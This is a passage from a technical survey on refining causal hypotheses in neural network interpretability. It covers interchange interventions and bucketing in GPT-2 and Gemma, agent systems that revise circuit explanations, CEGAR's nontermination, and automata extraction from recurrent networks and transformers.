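2. Find an alignment, either with DAS or by swapping whole activation vectors. An IIA near 100% suggests that the hypothesis may need no repair, and an IIA near chance suggests that the site is uninformative. The remaining steps are for scores in between.
3. Join every two inputs that swap cleanly, meaning in both directions, and look for large groups in which almost every pair is joined. These groups are called buckets.
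4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest group in which every pair is joined is NP-hard, so the program in step 3 uses a greedy search. The search runs once from each of the ten inputs with the most connections. Each run repeatedly adds the input that keeps the share of joined pairs highest, and stops when any further addition would push that share below 98%. The program keeps the largest of the ten groups as a bucket, removes its inputs and repeats the search on the rest. The inputs left at the end form the last bucket.

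The 98% threshold is stricter for small groups than for large ones. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, so a single unjoined pair lowers the share of joined pairs to 97.8%. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and up to 99 of them can be unjoined.

The buckets only separate inputs, and the analyst still has to turn that division into a change to the high-level model.

### Rebuilding a formula in GPT-2 small

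The three-bit example comes from the logic task. Each prompt contains five solved examples followed by six tokens, t0 to t5. Each bit compares two tokens: o1 is true if t2 and t4 differ, o2 if t0 and t5 differ, and o3 if t1 and t3 match. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small only on the answers, so the network could have learned (o1 AND o2) OR o3, or the equivalent formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which uses different intermediate steps.

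The first hypothesis placed only the output, o5, at a site in layer 7, where the IIA was about 0.78. The search divided the inputs into two buckets. Swaps mostly succeeded within each bucket and mostly failed between them. o4, the result of o1 AND o2, was always false in one bucket and always true in the other. The researchers therefore replaced the single variable o5 with a model in which o4 and o3 determine o5.

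They then repeated the procedure on o4. DAS found a near-perfect site for it in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. At the weaker site, the search again produced two buckets, and o1 was always false in one of them. They concluded that o4 breaks down into o1 and o2. A separate alignment search over all the variables placed o3 at the site from the first pass and o1 at the site from the second. The final hypothesis matches the first formula and rules out the second.

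The second pass is harder to interpret than the first. Suppose the layer 5 site carries exactly o1. A swap then makes the network output

(o1(source) AND o2(base)) OR o3(base),

while the hypothesis predicts

(o1(source) AND o2(source)) OR o3(base).

These can differ only if the two inputs have different values of o2. Dividing the inputs by o2 would therefore remove every failure, whereas dividing them by o1 would leave failures among the inputs with o1 = 1. One would expect a clean division by o1 from a site that carries o2. The buckets are good evidence that o4 has parts, but the researchers needed the separate alignment search to determine which part the site carries.

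### Diagnoses without a rebuilt hypothesis

The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled one of the containers. To answer, the network must track which name goes with which container, a task known as entity binding. The hypothesis was that the network finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that position.

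Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15. Only 24% of the 130,816 pairs formed from their 512 prompts were joined. With the statements numbered from 0 to 9, the well-explained bucket consisted mainly of questions about statements 0, 1, 2 and 9, while questions about statements 3 to 8 fell mainly into the other bucket.

A classifier that used only the statement's number learned the same rule. Among the inputs it assigned to the good bucket, the IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs succeeded in both directions. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. It reached 98% and 97% on the same two measures. The activations therefore contain information beyond the statement's number about when the positional hypothesis holds. The researchers did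 not turn these features into a new variable, so the classifier predicts the failures but does not explain them.

The third test used Llama-3.1-8B and RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, to look for a subspace that carries only the language spoken in a city. Training with a version of DAS aimed to find a subspace that, when swapped, would both change the network's answer about language and preserve its answers about the city's country, continent, time zone and coordinates. On new inputs, the IIA was only 14.3%.

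About 10% of pairs were joined. The search found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, and left the other cities in a bucket with a very low IIA.

The 98% is weak evidence because, when both cities are English-speaking, the high-level model predicts that the swap changes nothing, so a site with no influence on the output would also pass. Swaps between languages are more informative, and they mostly failed. Li and colleagues conclude that training kept the other attributes out of the subspace only by also losing much of the language information.

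In all three tests, a program ran the swaps, formed the buckets and trained the classifiers. People chose the task, wrote the first hypothesis, picked the imperfect site to examine, and worked out what the inputs in a bucket had in common and what to do about it. Only the logic task ended with a rebuilt hypothesis, and the researchers had written the formula for that task themselves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from. They also expect large, clean buckets to be harder to find when a hypothesis has several interacting variables.

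### Adding mechanisms to the positional account

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found by hand the division between the ends and the middle of the list, and had then repaired the positional hypothesis. Earlier studies had supported that hypothesis on lists of two or three statements, but it fitted poorly on lists of seven.

The researchers proposed two further mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the network looks up the statement that contains the word in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, it holds a pointer that leads directly to the answer word. They then designed pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different output:

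| Position | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Suppose we swap the last token's activations from the source run into the base run. The source question is about the second statement, so the positional mechanism predicts "jam", the second item in the base. The lexical mechanism carries over "Ann" and predicts "ale", which Ann loves in the base. The reflexive mechanism carries over a pointer to "pie" and predicts "pie", which also appears in the base. If the swap has no effect, the network still answers "tea".

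An ordinary failed intervention shows only that the positional prediction was wrong. With these pairs, the wrong answer also suggests which mechanism produced it.

In a small Gemma model, on lists of 20 statements, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle matched none of the three predictions but came from statements close to the predicted position. The model seemed to represent position only approximately.

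The answer "pie" could still mean that the swap had carried over the finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, the researchers changed the source so that its answer, "cod", did not appear in the base. After the swap, the network did not answer "cod", which would be expected if it had received a pointer to a word that wasn't there. The same swap one layer later did make it answer "cod", so the network can name words that are absent from the base.

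### How much the fit improved

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a model that gives each statement i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the positions favoured by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w and the width σ are fitted to the network's behaviour.

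The data covered all 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, with 150 swaps for each. The researchers averaged the network's output probabilities for each combination, fitted the model to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the remainder. They measured fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. Each statement in this task contained three items, and the fit depended on which of them the question asked for:

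| Model | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position, lexical and reflexive | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blurred position and reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Blurred position and lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All three, with blurred position | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Every statement equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

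The average fit rose from 0.44 to 0.95. The original account scored lower than treating every statement as equally likely (0.50), because it assigned all the probability to a single statement that was often wrong.

Each of the repair's two changes raises the average on its own. Blurring the position raises it to about 0.76, and adding the other two mechanisms while keeping the position exact raises it to about 0.85. Blurring replaces a rule that returns one answer with a rule that returns a probability for each possible answer, without a split or a new variable. Xia and Bareinboim's method makes a similar replacement for merged values.

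The first and last columns also show why the network needs two extra mechanisms. A language model processes text from left to right, so at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" it cannot yet store "tea" with "Tim" for use in answering "Who loves tea?", and the lexical mechanism doesn't work. Leaving out that mechanism therefore makes almost no difference for questions about the first item, while leaving out the reflexive one reduces the fit to 0.69. The lexical mechanism matters more for questions about the third item.

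The 0.95 comes from comparing averages over many swaps, so it is not an IIA and does not mean that the model predicts 95% of individual answers. The evidence for the three mechanisms is broad, however, since the same pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The balance between the mechanisms also changed when the researchers put irrelevant sentences between the statements. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first statement. Weights fitted to short lists may therefore fail on long ones and require another repair.

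The researchers learned from failed interventions where the positional account was weak, but they came up with the lexical and reflexive mechanisms themselves. Bucketing later located the weak region automatically. Bucketing alone would have supported only a narrower claim about the first three statements and the last.

### Choosing among several partial models

The combined model for entity binding builds on work by Pîslar and colleagues, who assign each input to exactly one high-level model. In entity binding, however, all three mechanisms contribute to every answer.

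In the addition task, GPT-2 small adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Every candidate model has one intermediate variable, which might hold a single number, the sum of two, or the total. With distributed alignment search (DAS), the researchers could find X, Y and Z separately in the first four layers. By the last layer, they could find only the total. In the layers between, each partial sum fitted some activation swaps but not others. X + Y fitted best, probably because the network processes X and Y before Z.

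They focused on layer 7 and tested each candidate model on pairs drawn from all 1,000 inputs. A pair scored 1 if the swap succeeded in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeded in one and 0 if it failed in both. For each candidate, a greedy algorithm collected as large a set of inputs as it could while keeping the average score above a chosen threshold. It assigned the largest set to the corresponding model, then repeated the search on the remaining inputs. It assigned any inputs left over to the trivial model.

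The threshold sets the trade-off between IIA and strength, which is the share of inputs with a non-trivial model. At thresholds of 90% to 100%, combined models explained more inputs than their component models alone, both in this task and on the logical expressions.

At 80%, the advantage disappeared because every model for the logical expressions, single or combined, covered all the inputs. An analyst who accepted 80% as the standard would have no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another, even though they make different claims about what layer 10 holds. The answers in this task are only true or false, so swaps often succeed by coincidence and 80% is not very demanding.

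The algorithm can only choose from the candidates it receives. If none of them describes what the network does with some inputs, the algorithm assigns those inputs to the trivial model, and the researchers have to think of a new candidate themselves.

### AI agents that revise hypotheses

In 2026, several groups gave this part of the work to language-model agents, which write and run their own experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, a system that takes a circuit (a set of network components that together produce some behaviour) and tries to explain what each component does.

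For each component, an agent records how the activations behave, writes a hypothesis about the component's role, and designs an intervention to test it. It then decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. A refuted hypothesis goes into the prompt used to generate the next one. After three unsuccessful hypotheses, the agent keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on.

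In one example of the loop, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied an attention head in Llama-3-8B on the task of adding three numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens. The agent first proposed that this head was one of the main components carrying the third number to the final position. Removing the head did not reduce accuracy, so the agent rejected the hypothesis.

The agent's second hypothesis was that the head is a backup that matters only when two other heads that carry the third number are missing. The agent removed all three heads, and accuracy dropped well below its level with only the other two removed. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy fell from 41% with those two removed to 12% with all three removed.

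A program revised this causal hypothesis after a failed intervention. The new version makes the head's effect depend on two other components, much as an analyst adds a variable when the effect of a swap depends on the base input. However, all the evidence comes from a damaged network. Removing the head alone changes nothing, so the result shows what the head can do when other parts fail, not that the intact network relies on it.

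The researchers measured HYVE's accuracy on 84 small transformers, whose components had known roles because the networks were trained to follow known programs. They tried four language models as the agent:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks described correctly | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| The same, without testing or revision | 65% | 69% | 60% | 24% |
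| Code runs without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| Quality of test plans, out of 2 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

Testing and revising hypotheses improved every model's results by 1 to 14 percentage points. The comparison removed both steps together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from revision. Khan and colleagues found that the three stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half its code failed to run. Claude's code was reliable, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis.

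Good results on small networks did not guarantee good results on Llama-3-8B. Claude described eight of ten components in Llama correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it.

The agents also needed the imposed procedure. When Claude worked on 31 of the small networks without the procedure, it described the task correctly just as often but ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four of the 31 cases, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

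HYVE's revisions are less constrained than CEGAR's. In CEGAR, a failed replay determines which states the next abstraction must separate, whereas HYVE's agent receives a sentence about what went wrong and can propose anything. Its instructions also require it to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation, so a badly designed test can eliminate a correct hypothesis. Because the component is fixed in advance, the agent can change the component's description but cannot look for the same role in other components.

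An earlier test found no clear benefit from repeated experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. A simpler system, which received one fixed set of results and answered immediately, agreed with the published explanations about as often.

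Memory complicates the comparison, because Claude could list the components of the published IOI circuit and their roles without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues therefore scrambled the experimental results to varying degrees. Performance fell sharply once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. The published explanations were not always reliable either. One head described as attending to the previous token gave that token the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. The small networks used to test HYVE avoid both problems, because their components' roles come from known programs and researchers had not already published explanations of those programs.

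Later systems have more freedom in what they revise. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a group of agents that can revise either the hypothesis or the experiment after checking the evidence, so a failed test need not count against the hypothesis. An agent may still choose badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) studied machine-learning research more generally. Experts found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to find new approaches after experiments falsified those hypotheses.

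*Bench the Weights* (2026) tests newer models on a related problem, finding and fixing bugs that researchers have planted in a network's weights. The agents repair the network as well as revise their hypotheses about it, as engineers repair a system after finding a real counterexample. A paired check runs the network on the same examples before and after an edit, so that random differences between samples don't hide a small improvement. OpenAI's models proposed such checks in 7 to 13% of their hypotheses, compared with 4% or less for nearly all the Claude and Gemini models. The four models with the highest recovery scores were all from OpenAI, but this doesn't establish that the checks caused their success.

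## Whether the loop ends

HYVE's agents give up on a component after three failed hypotheses. CEGAR needs no such limit on a finite system, because only finitely many splits are possible and CEGAR never undoes one. An interpretability researcher can't count on either condition. Verification engineers can't always count on a finite number of splits either, since the programs they check often have infinitely many states.

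### Programs on which CEGAR runs forever

A hardware design has a fixed number of bits, but engineers often treat the integers in a program as unlimited. The refinement procedure then describes classes of states with predicates, which are statements such as "y < 0" that are true or false in each state. Each false alarm adds another predicate. Gulavani, Henzinger and colleagues (2006), in *SYNERGY*, give a short program for which the supply of predicates never runs out:

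1. Set x = 0 and y = 0.
2. While y ≥ 0, replace y with y + x.
3. Report an error.

The program never reports an error, because y stays at 0 and step 2 repeats forever. The first abstract model records only which step the program has reached, so it contains a path that leaves the loop immediately. The procedure removes this path by adding the predicate y < 0. The next false alarm goes round the loop once and leads to the predicate y + x < 0, and the one after that leads to y + 2x < 0.

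The refinement never ends, because the predicates found so far never rule out every state that leads to an error. For example, if x were −1 and y were k, the program would go round the loop k + 1 times and then report an error. The program can't reach that state, since x is always 0, but none of the predicates rules it out.

An invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the loop. Here, the invariant that x and y are both at least 0 would settle whether the program can reach an error, because it means y can never fall. No algorithm can find such an invariant in every case, because whether a program can reach an error is undecidable in general. Any method that never gives a wrong answer must therefore fail to answer for some programs.

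Refinement can also be very slow on a loop that does end. Another program by Gulavani and colleagues counts i from 0 to 1,000, then reports an error if its input is zero or negative. A standard refinement tool adds the predicates i = 0, i = 1 and so on up to i = 999 before it finds the error.

### Removing many false alarms at once

The remedies all try to learn more from a false alarm than that one path is impossible.

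One remedy is interpolation. On an impossible path, the facts established by the early steps contradict the conditions the later steps require. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the early steps and still contradicts the later ones. It can leave out facts irrelevant to the contradiction.

*Explicit-Value Analysis Based on CEGAR and Interpolation* (Beyer and Löwe, 2012) illustrates a related technique with a program that sets `flag` to 0, counts `ticks` in a loop of unknown length, and reports an error if `flag` is above 0. An analysis that tracks every variable finds a new value of `ticks` on each iteration and runs out of time or memory. The paper's method identifies `flag = 0` as the only fact the proof needs and proves the program correct after a single refinement.

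Interpolation can still produce facts that apply to only one path. *Path Invariants* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a loop that runs n times. Each pass adds either 1 to a and 2 to b, or 2 to a and 1 to b, so a + b should equal 3n at the end. If i counts the passes, a standard tool may add the facts i = k, a = k and b = 2k in its kth refinement, and never finish. Beyer and colleagues instead turn the impossible path into a small program that keeps the loop, and search for an invariant of that program. The invariant a + b = 3i removes the path and all longer paths that repeat the same steps.

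Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski (2009), in *Refinement of Trace Abstraction*, refine a set of traces (sequences of program statements) instead of a set of states. In their example, a program sets x and y to 0, adds 1 to x any number of times, and must never reach a state where x or y equals −1. The first false alarm is a trace that adds 1 to x once and then passes a test for y = −1. This is impossible because y stays 0 however many times the program adds 1 to x. The method builds an automaton that accepts all traces that are impossible for this reason. A second automaton covers the traces that end with x = −1, which completes the proof. An automaton that accepted only the first false alarm would also be a valid refinement, but it would remove just one of infinitely many traces.

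Synergy, the algorithm of Gulavani and colleagues, combines refinement with ordinary test runs. On the program that counts to 1,000, it might first test the input a = 45, which goes through the loop 1,000 times and stops just short of the error. It then looks for an input that follows the same path and takes one more step. The input a = −5 does this and reaches the error, so Synergy needs only two tests instead of a thousand refinements.

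Gulavani and colleagues compared Synergy with SLAM, a verification tool from Microsoft, on 20 small programs. Synergy finished on all 20, while SLAM did not finish within 20 minutes on six. But on four of those six, Synergy relied on an extra step that generalises predicates, and Gulavani and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Without such a step, Synergy also runs forever on the program with y + x.

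An interpretability analyst can get stuck in the same way. In the example of the larger of two numbers, the high-level model used a flag for which number is larger, and swaps failed when the source had a different gap between its numbers. An analyst who splits the flag after each failure might add a value for a gap of 6, then one for 8, then one for 10. The inputs can be any positive numbers, so the splitting never ends. Somebody has to think of using a variable that holds the size of the gap, which repairs all the failures at once, as an invariant does for a program.

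### Continuous activations

Activations are real numbers, so an analyst can keep dividing them more finely and the loop may never end. Computers store them with finite precision, which limits the number of splits, but a layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible settings. That limit is too large to ensure that the loop ends in a practical amount of time.

An analyst who groups inputs instead of activations gets a better limit, because n inputs allow at most n − 1 splits. With 1,000 prompts, a loop that only splits groups would end after at most 999 rounds. But this limit applies only to those prompts, and a new prompt can start the loop again.

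For networks that accept or reject strings of any length, the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the condition for a finite end point to exist. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever ending is added to both, the network accepts both or rejects both. A finite automaton can exactly describe the accepted strings if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) builds on this theorem.

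The set of strings with an even number of b's has two classes, so a two-state automaton is enough. Balanced parentheses have infinitely many, because "(" needs one closing parenthesis, "((" needs two, and so on. If a network handled parentheses correctly to any depth, a loop that builds finite automata could never describe it exactly.

### Repairs that undo earlier successes

In CEGAR, a false alarm that one refinement removes cannot come back, because later refinements only divide the classes further. Heizmann and colleagues' method likewise never has to withdraw an automaton, because each one accepts only impossible traces and adding another doesn't change that.

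A successful interchange intervention is evidence only about the site where the researcher performed it. If the researcher learns a new alignment after a failure, interventions that succeeded at the old site may fail at the new one.

This can happen even in the three-bit example. With y aligned to the site that carries o3, 12 of the 64 swaps fail. Suppose the analyst runs a new alignment search on those 12 failures alone, and the search moves y to the site that carries o4. The network now outputs

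o4(source) OR o3(base),

while the hypothesis still predicts o4(source) OR o3(source). Nine of the 12 failures disappear, so the repair looks like a success. But 21 of the 52 swaps that used to succeed now fail, which brings the total to 24. If the analyst searches again using only these 24 failures, moving y back to its old site fixes 21 of them. The loop can go back and forth between the two sites forever, and each move will look like progress.

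The analyst can prevent this by keeping a record of every tested pair and accepting a repair only if it lowers the total number of failures. On a fixed set of pairs, this loop must end, since starting from 12 failures it can accept at most 12 repairs. It may end too early, though, if several changes would reduce failures only in combination. Adding new pairs can also raise the number of failures again.

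Approximation errors can also build up, and Li and colleagues warn that this may make their method less effective on more complex hypotheses.

### The lookup table at the end

If an analyst only ever splits classes on a finite set of inputs, every input could at worst end up in its own class. For the three-bit network, the result would be a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of base and source. The table would have an IIA of 100%, but it wouldn't show that the output depends only on o4 in the base and o3 in the source.

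If refinement ends up reproducing the full system, verification can still succeed, provided the computer can handle it. The engineer wants to know whether a property holds, and checking the full system gives the right answer. Heizmann and colleagues prove that a suitable abstraction exists for every correct program by using the program as its own abstraction, though they remark that the argument offers no further insight. An interpretability researcher wants an explanation, so a copy of the network is no use.

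*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) shows that an exact copy of a network can be far from an explanation of it. Huang and colleagues translate small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, into D-RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the transformer's own. The translation is exact if the steps that rescale the network's activations can be replaced with linear ones.

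For a four-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the translation has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers removed every part that made little difference to the answers, which left a three-line program that counts the characters and picks the most common one. The translation of a one-layer transformer trained on the same task has only 56 lines and reduces to an equivalent three-line program.

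### Size penalties and budgets

To stop before the lookup table, an analyst can charge for size and look for the model with the lowest value of

failed pairs + λ × number of entries.

Here an entry is one combination of values for which the model gives an output, and λ is the number of failures the analyst would accept to save one entry. Three models of the swaps at the o3 site compare as follows:

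| Predicted output after the swap | Entries | Failed pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3(source) | 2 | 8 | 8 + 2λ |
| o4(base) OR o3(source) | 4 | 0 | 4λ |
| Lookup table | 64 | 0 | 64λ |

The second model scores best for any λ between 0 and 4. If λ is 0, the lookup table scores equally well, and if λ is above 4, a model that is wrong about one pair in eight scores best. A wide range of λ values gives the right answer in this example, but nothing in the network determines which value to use.

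Huang and colleagues try many penalties, which produce programs of different lengths. They keep the shortest program that, on at least 90% of inputs, gives the same answer as the network at every position that counts. Up to 10% of inputs may go unexplained.

Whether such a program exists seems to depend on what the network has learned. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on short inputs and also tested them on longer ones. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying, they could extract short programs from the networks that handled longer inputs, but not from those that didn't. On formal languages, they succeeded for nine of the 14 languages where the network handled longer inputs, and for none of the three where it didn't. They suggest that networks that fail on longer inputs probably contain no short program. The method can also fail for other reasons, as it did for the remaining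 five of the 14 languages. In one of those cases, they could not make the rescaling steps linear.

A budget is a simpler way to guarantee that the loop ends. Li and colleagues' program lets the user set a maximum number of buckets, and other methods limit the running time. But when the budget runs out, the analyst can't tell whether one more round would have been enough or whether no small model exists. An analyst who decides when to stop by watching the score needs error bounds that allow for repeated checking, such as Asiaee's.

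### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

The clearest case of a refinement loop on neural networks predates the interchange intervention. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) took recurrent networks trained to accept or reject strings and tried to extract a finite automaton that makes the same decisions. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, the state vector, after each symbol.

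They used Angluin's L* as the learner and the trained network as the teacher. The program checks whether a string belongs to the set by running the network on it. Checking a whole automaton is much harder, because it might differ from the network on any of infinitely many strings.

Weiss and colleagues therefore gave the program a second hypothesis to compare with the automaton. It divides the space of state vectors into regions and treats each as one state. The transitions out of a region come only from the first state vector the search reaches there. Unlike the abstract model in CEGAR, this hypothesis is not an over-approximation, because other vectors in the region may behave differently.

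The program explores both hypotheses in parallel, one symbol at a time, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

- **The automaton and the network classify a string differently.** The program gives the string to L* as a counterexample.
- **Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton.** L* proposes automata without redundant states, so there is some ending for which the automaton accepts one string and rejects the other. The program adds this ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the automaton is wrong about either, L* receives a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region contains state vectors that the network treats differently, and the program splits it.

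Running the network is enough to decide which hypothesis is at fault, because both make predictions about ordinary strings. A failed interchange intervention is harder to interpret partly because it puts the network in an artificial state.

To split a region, the program trains a support-vector machine to separate the new state vector from those that reached the region earlier. This classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each such split adds exactly one region. A concrete input justifies every such split and every state in the extracted automaton.

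Earlier methods fixed the regions in advance. When Weiss and colleagues followed a 1996 method and divided each dimension of the state vector into two intervals, even their smallest networks had 2^50 possible regions. After 1,000 seconds the automata were still incomplete, and many had more than 60,000 states.

### When the extraction stopped

A loop that starts with a single region can end too soon, because a one-state automaton may already agree with that one-region abstraction. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues supplied one accepted and one rejected string at the start and made the first split much finer than the later ones. Even so, one run ended with a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

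The opposite problem was more common. For some networks the loop ran for a long time and produced automata with more than 30,000 states, so the researchers set limits on time or size. When a run reached its limit, they kept the last automaton that L* had proposed.

On seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states, the program found the correct automaton in under two seconds each time. The researchers also trained networks on random languages with ten-state automata and three symbols, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. For one type of network, the results were as follows, with three runs for each size:

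| Hidden size | Time | States in the three automata | Agreement with the network on strings of length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All three runs reached the limit | 11, 11, 155 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 11 seconds on average | 11, 10, 11 | 99.9% |
| 500 | All three runs reached the limit | 10, 10, 10 | 99.9% |

Six of the nine runs never finished, but their automata were as accurate as those from the other three. In a larger set of 54 runs, 36 finished with exactly the language the network had been trained on.

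The pattern was very different for balanced parentheses. The training strings had up to 11 levels of nesting, with letters among the parentheses. Every automaton L* built handled parentheses to some fixed depth, and every counterexample raised this depth by one. This is also how refinement tools progress when they add one predicate for each round of a program's loop. After 400 seconds, the automata had reached a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the researchers used random sampling to find counterexamples instead, the automata reached a depth of only two or three, and agreement was 87% for one network and 94% for the other.

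The search also exposed mistakes in the networks. One network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the program found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that this network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

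L* never extracted a useful automaton from the email network. After 178 seconds it produced a 134-state automaton that did almost no better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned. The run was still worthwhile because they could check each counterexample against a separate specification, the definition of an email address, and so find real errors in the network without a good model of it.

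### From recurrent networks to transformers

Transformers don't have a state vector that they update after each symbol, so researchers had to look for states elsewhere. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024), Zhang, Wei and Sun trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the imitation. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), Adriaensen and Maene object that the regions then belong to the imitation and not to the transformer. They instead used the transformer's activations just before the output step.

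Their transformers had a single layer and learned seven simple languages, with three training runs per language. The program recovered the target automaton in 19 of the 21 runs, usually in about 0.2 seconds. The other two reached the 30-second limit.

The results for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, show that a quick finish can be misleading. The program recovered the correct parity automaton in two of three runs. But the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of 100-symbol strings the extracted automata matched the transformers only about half the time. The search stopped after comparing the automata and transformers on short strings, before reaching the lengths at which they differ.

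A loop also can't find states that the activations don't separate. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, sorted the activations into four clusters, and compared the transitions between clusters with those of the real process. The table gives the mismatch, which would be 0 for a perfect copy:

| How clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
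|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the state is hard to infer from the symbols, the clusters are hardly better than shuffled labels, even though the network predicts the next symbol almost as well as possible. An untrained network does nearly as well as a trained one when the state is easy to infer. Finding a good set of states therefore does not always mean that the network has learned them.

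Some researchers avoid the problem by training networks that are easier to convert into programs. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses a transformer with discrete internal steps and extracts a program by running statistical tests on its attention patterns and fitting formulas to its arithmetic. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies restricted transformers that translate directly into Python code.

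One of their programs labels each item in a list with the number of times it appears. It scored 100% on a random test set, but a solver, which searches for errors by logic instead of sampling, found that the program answers six when the list contains seven 4s. Lee and colleagues read the code and saw that the program counts to seven correctly but has no label for seven, because that label never appeared in the training examples. They added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols.

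Checking every list was possible only because there were so few, and Lee and colleagues note that the resources verification requires restrict them to small domains. Readable code can also be long. In the programs they wrote by hand to see what such networks can express, some operations needed many layers or large lookup tables.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, because its training data is so varied. They think language models may contain short programs for individual tasks, but have not tested this.

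## What a finished loop guarantees

A refinement loop may stop because no failures are left, because the score is good enough, or because the budget has run out. What the analyst can then conclude depends on how the program built the model and chose the tests. Researchers have developed three kinds of guarantee, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes |
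|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every input in a stated region | The simplified network errs in only one direction |
| Certificate within a set of hypotheses | Every permitted intervention up to a stated size | The set contains a correct hypothesis |
| Statistical certificate | The average result over a stated range of tests | The analyst draws the tests at random, with known probabilities |

### Proofs from merged neurons

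Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, applied CEGAR to neural networks almost unchanged. Their specification is that a network's single output never exceeds a limit c for any input in a given region. Many properties that involve several outputs fit this form after the engineer adds a few neurons. The abstract model is a smaller network N̄, built from the original network N so that

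N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x.

If N̄ never exceeds c, neither does N. N̄ may still exceed c on an input where N does not, which is a false alarm. High-level models that predict a single outcome for each case can usually err in either direction, so a proof about such a model may not hold for the network.

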